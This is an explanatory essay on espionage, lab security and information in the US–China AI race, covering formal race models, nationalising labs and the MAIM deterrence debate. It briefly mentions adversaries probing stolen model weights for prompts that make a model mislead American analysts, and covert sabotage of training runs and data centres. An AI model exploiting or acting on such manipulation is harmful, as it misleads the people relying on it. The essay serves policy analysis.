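In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic had already adapted a version of Claude for work with classified documents. Such models typically run on secure servers cut off from the public internet, and every US intelligence agency was using models from these companies by then, according to Hindustan Times.

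This work gives foreign intelligence services another reason to target the companies. A service that stole a model's weights could look for questions that would lead the model to give American analysts wrong answers. A developer's staff may also know which tasks the agencies want to automate. Ellis argued for targeting Chinese firms because state and private business are hard to separate, and Chinese officials could now make the same argument about American AI developers.

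Still, American companies can resist their government more openly. When Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A Chinese developer could hardly do that to its own military. But the US government can also intervene in companies it doesn't own. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its strongest models, and later lifted the restriction, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Trung Quốc siết chặt xuất khẩu công nghệ trí tuệ nhân tạo*.

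On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Its leaders include Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael. The task force reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Days earlier, AI companies had agreed to voluntary standards and to work with independent auditors.

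The Force's powers over developers were still unclear when InfoCom's *Ο Τραμπ ανακοίνωσε ομάδα για την AI μετά τη συμφωνία αυτορρύθμισης* (2026) described it. Clayton expected arrangements to develop through discussion, as they had for risk models in finance. If the Force comes to hold details of several companies' unreleased models, a spy with one source on its staff could learn about all of them. Independent auditors would also mean more outsiders know a company's secrets. But having the head of US intelligence in charge might make it easier to warn companies about foreign agents.

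### Nationalising or sealing the laboratories

If the US government took over a developer, it could impose the vetting, travel limits and criminal penalties of a state programme. It could also stop distillation by closing public access to the developer's models. Theft would be harder but still possible, as the Soviet spies at Los Alamos showed.

After a takeover, the government would have to improve security substantially. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly reach only about level 3 on RAND's security scale, and even that rating is uncertain, because Anthropic says RAND had no access to its systems. A takeover also could not protect methods that have already leaked, and it would probably attract more spying.

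A sealed developer would lose its customers, and the government would have to replace the revenue that helps pay for its chips. The developer might also lose many of its researchers, including foreigners who failed the vetting and Americans who preferred a company that let them publish and travel. If the best of them joined competitors abroad, they would take with them some of the knowledge the United States had meant to protect from theft.

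A less drastic option would be to leave the public products alone and seal only the most valuable work, such as unreleased weights and the newest training methods. Models adapted for intelligence agencies already run on separate servers. But each begins as a commercial model, so a thief who copied the weights before they reached the secure network would get most of what the government was trying to protect. Security would have to begin where the developer trains the model, and vetting and compartmentation would slow down the researchers there more than anyone else.

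## How knowledge of a rival's progress affects a race

If the United States stopped information from leaking out of its AI laboratories, China would know less about American developers' progress, which might make the race safer or more dangerous. A developer can slow down and test its models properly if it learns that it is far ahead, but it may skip tests to stay in front if it learns that a rival is close behind. Researchers have modeled this choice mathematically, and small changes in their assumptions can reverse the conclusion about whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer.

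### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

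A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Since skipping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score, the most skilled team usually wins when µ is large.

In the first condition, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought AI research at the time was close to this, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Each of the *n* teams then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the gain is ε*se*/µ. The team also adds ε/*n* to the risk of disaster, because it might win with less safety. The gain equals the added risk when *s* = µ/(*en*).

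In the second condition, each team knows only its own capability, *x*. In the third, all teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. It chooses this level because the runner-up then gains nothing by taking more risk to overtake it.

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk of disaster | Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 |
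|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ ≥ en | 0 |
| Their own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)^n/[(n + 1)µ^n] | 1/3 |
| Every team's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ < e; otherwise add (µ − e)^(n+1)/[e(n + 1)µ^n] | 5/12 |

In the two-team example, the average risk of disaster rises from zero to 33% and then to about 42% as the teams learn more, but in a particular race knowledge can raise or lower the risk. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.8 and the rival's is 1.4. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9 and wins with a 10% risk of disaster. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader sees a gap of 0.4 and cuts its safety level to 0.4, which raises the risk to 60%. But if the rival's capability is only 0.6, a leader who knows this takes every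 precaution, and the risk falls from 10% to zero.

Knowing about rivals raises the average risk here because close races are fairly common. When teams know only their own capability, the race is dangerous only if all of them are weak, which becomes rare as skill matters more (higher µ). At µ = 10, the risk is 1.3% if the two teams know only their own capability and 9.7% if they know both. Knowing both can instead lower the risk when the teams dislike each other less (lower *e*) and skill matters less. At *e* = 0.5 and µ = 1, it lowers the risk from 56% to 42%.

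The number of competitors can matter much more than what they know. If the original example had five teams instead of two, the three risks would be 60%, 67% and 67%.

A successful spy usually informs only one side, a case Armstrong and colleagues did not consider. Their formulas can still give a rough idea of the effect if the other side suspects nothing. In the close race above, the leader's score is 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9. A rival with a capability of 1.4 that learns this can win by setting its own safety just below 0.5, which raises the risk of disaster from 10% to about 50%. If the leader spies instead, it learns that the rival's score will be only 0.7, so it can take every precaution and still win. Spying by the laggard therefore raises the risk and spying by the leader lowers it, but in this example the two effects cancel out when averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities, and the risk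 stays at a third.

### When luck can decide the race

Armstrong and his co-authors assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of their set-up but dropped that assumption. Two states compete, and each one's performance *k* is again its capability minus its safety. State 1 wins with probability:

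P = exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)]

Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state that leads by 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 77% if it is 6 and 98% if it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leader always wins and the model becomes a two-team version of the earlier one.

In both models, enmity makes a race more dangerous, and states that know nothing, even about their own capability, are at least as safe as states that know only their own. Governments cannot restore that ignorance by keeping secrets from each other, because each would still know its own programme. The useful comparison is therefore between private and mutual knowledge, and which is safer depends on decisiveness. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9 and µ of 1.44, mutual knowledge was more dangerous when *m* was above 6 and safer when it was below.

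Close rivals who can see each other's progress are the most reckless in a decisive race, but they also restore their precautions fastest as the race becomes less decisive, because cutting corners achieves little when luck matters. Weak states that cannot see their rivals' progress change their behaviour more slowly.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that it was narrowly behind, and it hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. That year Nikita Khrushchev also boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had learned that the Soviet Union had only four long-range missiles to its own 40.

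The missile case supports the claim that a state may race because it wrongly thinks it is behind. The model predicts that a large known gap should calm a race, but the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after it had learned that it was ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) raises a similar doubt. In its experiment, human players who saw they were behind chose unsafe development more often. If governments behave like these players, telling a state that it is far behind could make it take more risks instead of giving up.

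Small leads between AI companies do not seem decisive today, since Google climbed from tenth to first on one index within two months. In such a race, knowing more about rivals probably helps calm the competition. The same knowledge might make the race more dangerous if AI took over most AI research and a developer could turn a lead of a few weeks into one nobody could close.

### Seeing a rival slow down

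In both models, teams choose their level of safety once. In reality, a developer can pause, see whether its rivals pause too, and resume if they don't. Knowledge about rivals then also lets each side make its restraint conditional on the other's.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop for good. The further the leading firm goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, a firm that stops may lose a lot of ground before its rival also stops. Each firm's best response to the other can then be to race forever, which makes disaster certain.

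Somewhat faster detection can destroy an arrangement in which both firms stop early if they have only moderate trust in each other's rationality. Each firm would like to stop second, and good intelligence reduces what it loses by waiting for proof that the rival has stopped. Very fast detection restores the arrangement.

Fudenberg and Koh returned to the subject in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for developers to "pace the frontier". In their model, firms can pause and resume development, and safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the risk of disaster is high enough, the leader pauses to let safety research catch up, even if no government forces it to. But pausing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal models until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

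A spy who reports on a rival's unreleased models shortens that delay. Armstrong's model leaves out this benefit because its teams cannot respond to each other over time. The benefit depends on both firms preferring a joint slowdown to a race, and on each believing what it learns. For example, a competitor that could confirm that Anthropic had postponed its next pretraining run would have had more reason to slow down too.

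### Deterrence that depends on detection

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed that states should base deterrence on what they see of each other's AI projects, an idea they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that alone possessed superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field, might be able to dominate all the others. Rivals would therefore have good reason to disable a state's project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would have less reason to start one. Sabotage could begin with covert interference in training runs and escalate to cyberattacks and, eventually, physical attacks on data centres.

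Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction in name, but its logic is different. As *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out, a nuclear power can wait because it can still retaliate after an attack. A state that waits while its rival completes a superintelligence may be unable to do anything afterwards. MAIM therefore works only if states detect a rival's attempt to build superintelligence while they can still stop it.

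In AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) disputed the premise that states can observe a rival's progress well enough to deter a bid for superintelligence. He argued that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because a better algorithm can change a developer's prospects without new hardware or buildings. DeepSeek's R1 had surprised American officials only months earlier. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for anyone to respond, or at any one of many separate laboratories. A state that missed a breakthrough could end up dominated, and one that misread a rival's ordinary cloud computing plans as a bid for superintelligence could start a needless war.

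In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research organisation, argued that the proposal is circular: the threat of sabotage is supposed to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state would need something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. He also doubted that sabotage would do more than delay a project. In simulation exercises he had taken part in, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued more slowly. He preferred to draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where outsiders can see more.

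Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that the most plausible route to superintelligence is many AI systems doing AI research without human help, and that most forecasts expect this process to take months or years. That would give rivals time to notice and act. They added that a threat can deter without a precise threshold. For example, American generals have never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out by taking down the power grid. Early, limited sabotage could also show a state that it had gone too far.

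They also objected that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a policy of sabotage makes mistaken reports more harmful. Suppose a government considers missing a real bid for superintelligence three times as bad as attacking a harmless project, and assumes that an attack would work. It should then attack whenever it thinks a bid is more than 25% likely. In the earlier example of an underground construction site, the ambiguous evidence raised the probability of a secret programme from 20% to 27%. This government would therefore attack, despite a 73% chance that the site was harmless.

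Michael Mazarr of RAND considers this kind of instability the worst feature of the proposal. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he quotes an earlier essay, written with two colleagues, that warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would justify a strike. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects and to invest in intelligence and resilience. But his idea of resilience includes hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, which would make it harder for each country to gather the intelligence he wants both to have.

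In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney assumes the United States is ahead and gives a 70% probability that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he thinks it 60% likely that Chinese attacks would delay American development by at least six months, and if that happened, 60% likely that the United States would back down. The probability of all three is about 25%. These figures are one analyst's judgement, and the 70% rests partly on his belief that American security is too weak to stop China from following the work inside US projects.

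### What theft does to a leader's margin

The discussion so far has assumed that the collector learns only how far a rival has got. Stealing weights or training methods also changes who is ahead and by how much. A single operation may do both. Arnold notes that spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing the means to get there first, and the target can rarely tell which is happening.

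Armstrong's model shows how theft could speed up a race. Suppose a leader with a capability of 1.8 knows that its rival is at 0.6 and takes every precaution. The rival then steals enough to reach 1.4. If the leader finds out, it cuts its safety to 0.4 to stay in front, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 60%. If the leader doesn't find out, it continues at full safety with a score of 0.8, and the rival can win by setting its own safety just below 0.6. The risk is then about 40%, so discovering the theft keeps the leader in front but raises the risk by about 20 percentage points.

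The fictional scenario *AI 2027* describes a similar reaction. As *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts, a foreign power in the scenario obtains a leading American model's weights, which leads to a sprint to copy and scale up the system instead of work on new safeguards.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if rivals can steal much of a lead, racing to build one brings less benefit, and a state has less reason to accept the risks. The argument is strongest before the race begins, when a government is deciding whether to spend hundreds of billions on a lead it may not keep. A company that has already built its data centres may respond to theft by trying to move faster than the thieves can copy. The paper concedes that better security could prevent theft, and that AI systems improving their own successors could quickly open a gap too large for stolen material to close.

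Theft could also make an attack less likely. Delaney suggests that if China could keep stealing American model weights, it might never fall far enough behind to fear domination, so it would have no need for sabotage. But its shortage of chips could still leave it behind.

Whether a smaller gap is safer also depends on how hostile the competitors are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Emery-Xu and his co-authors model a race in which a larger gap increases the danger between bitter enemies but reduces it between milder rivals. A milder rival that is behind holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up, so a theft that lets it catch up removes that restraint. A bitter enemy may use the technology while still far behind. The effect of the gap does not reverse in this way in Armstrong's model, because only the winner can cause a disaster there.

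A leader can also share knowledge deliberately. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Most states made a similar bargain under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty when they agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power. If the laggard steals the discoveries instead, it promises nothing, and the leader may have less left to offer in exchange for restraint.

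### If development moves behind state secrecy

A secret national programme would remove many of the sources rivals now use to follow companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy, and that secrecy makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. Racing governments might therefore hide their programmes, then find it harder to stop racing because they cannot see each other's progress.

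In a very decisive race, some secrecy could help, because close rivals have less reason to cut corners if they don't know how close they are. A government takeover could also replace several competing American companies with one project, and in Armstrong's model having fewer teams matters a great deal. But the remaining competitors would be states, which may have more to fear from losing to each other than companies do. They would also find it harder to confirm that a rival had paused, or to tell whether a data centre was ordinary or part of a bid for dominance. As long as the race is not very decisive, secrecy probably adds more danger than it removes.

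American developers are easier to spy on than Chinese ones, so China probably knows more about American progress than the United States knows about Chinese progress. As long as China is behind, this resembles the case in which only the laggard can see its rival's progress, and so learns exactly how much risk it must take to win. If only the United States became more secretive, that danger would shrink, but China would have more reason to fear American progress that it could no longer see.

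Strong security against theft also tends to hide progress. Delaney lists avoiding RAND's level 5 among the policies a supporter of MAIM might favour, because weaker security would give rivals a clearer view and make cyberattacks more effective. Weaker security would also make weights and training methods easier to steal, including for people with no interest in stability. A developer can instead publish measures of its progress while guarding its methods, as OpenAI did with its pretraining loss. A secret state programme could do the same, but its rivals would not believe the figures without inspections or spies of their own.
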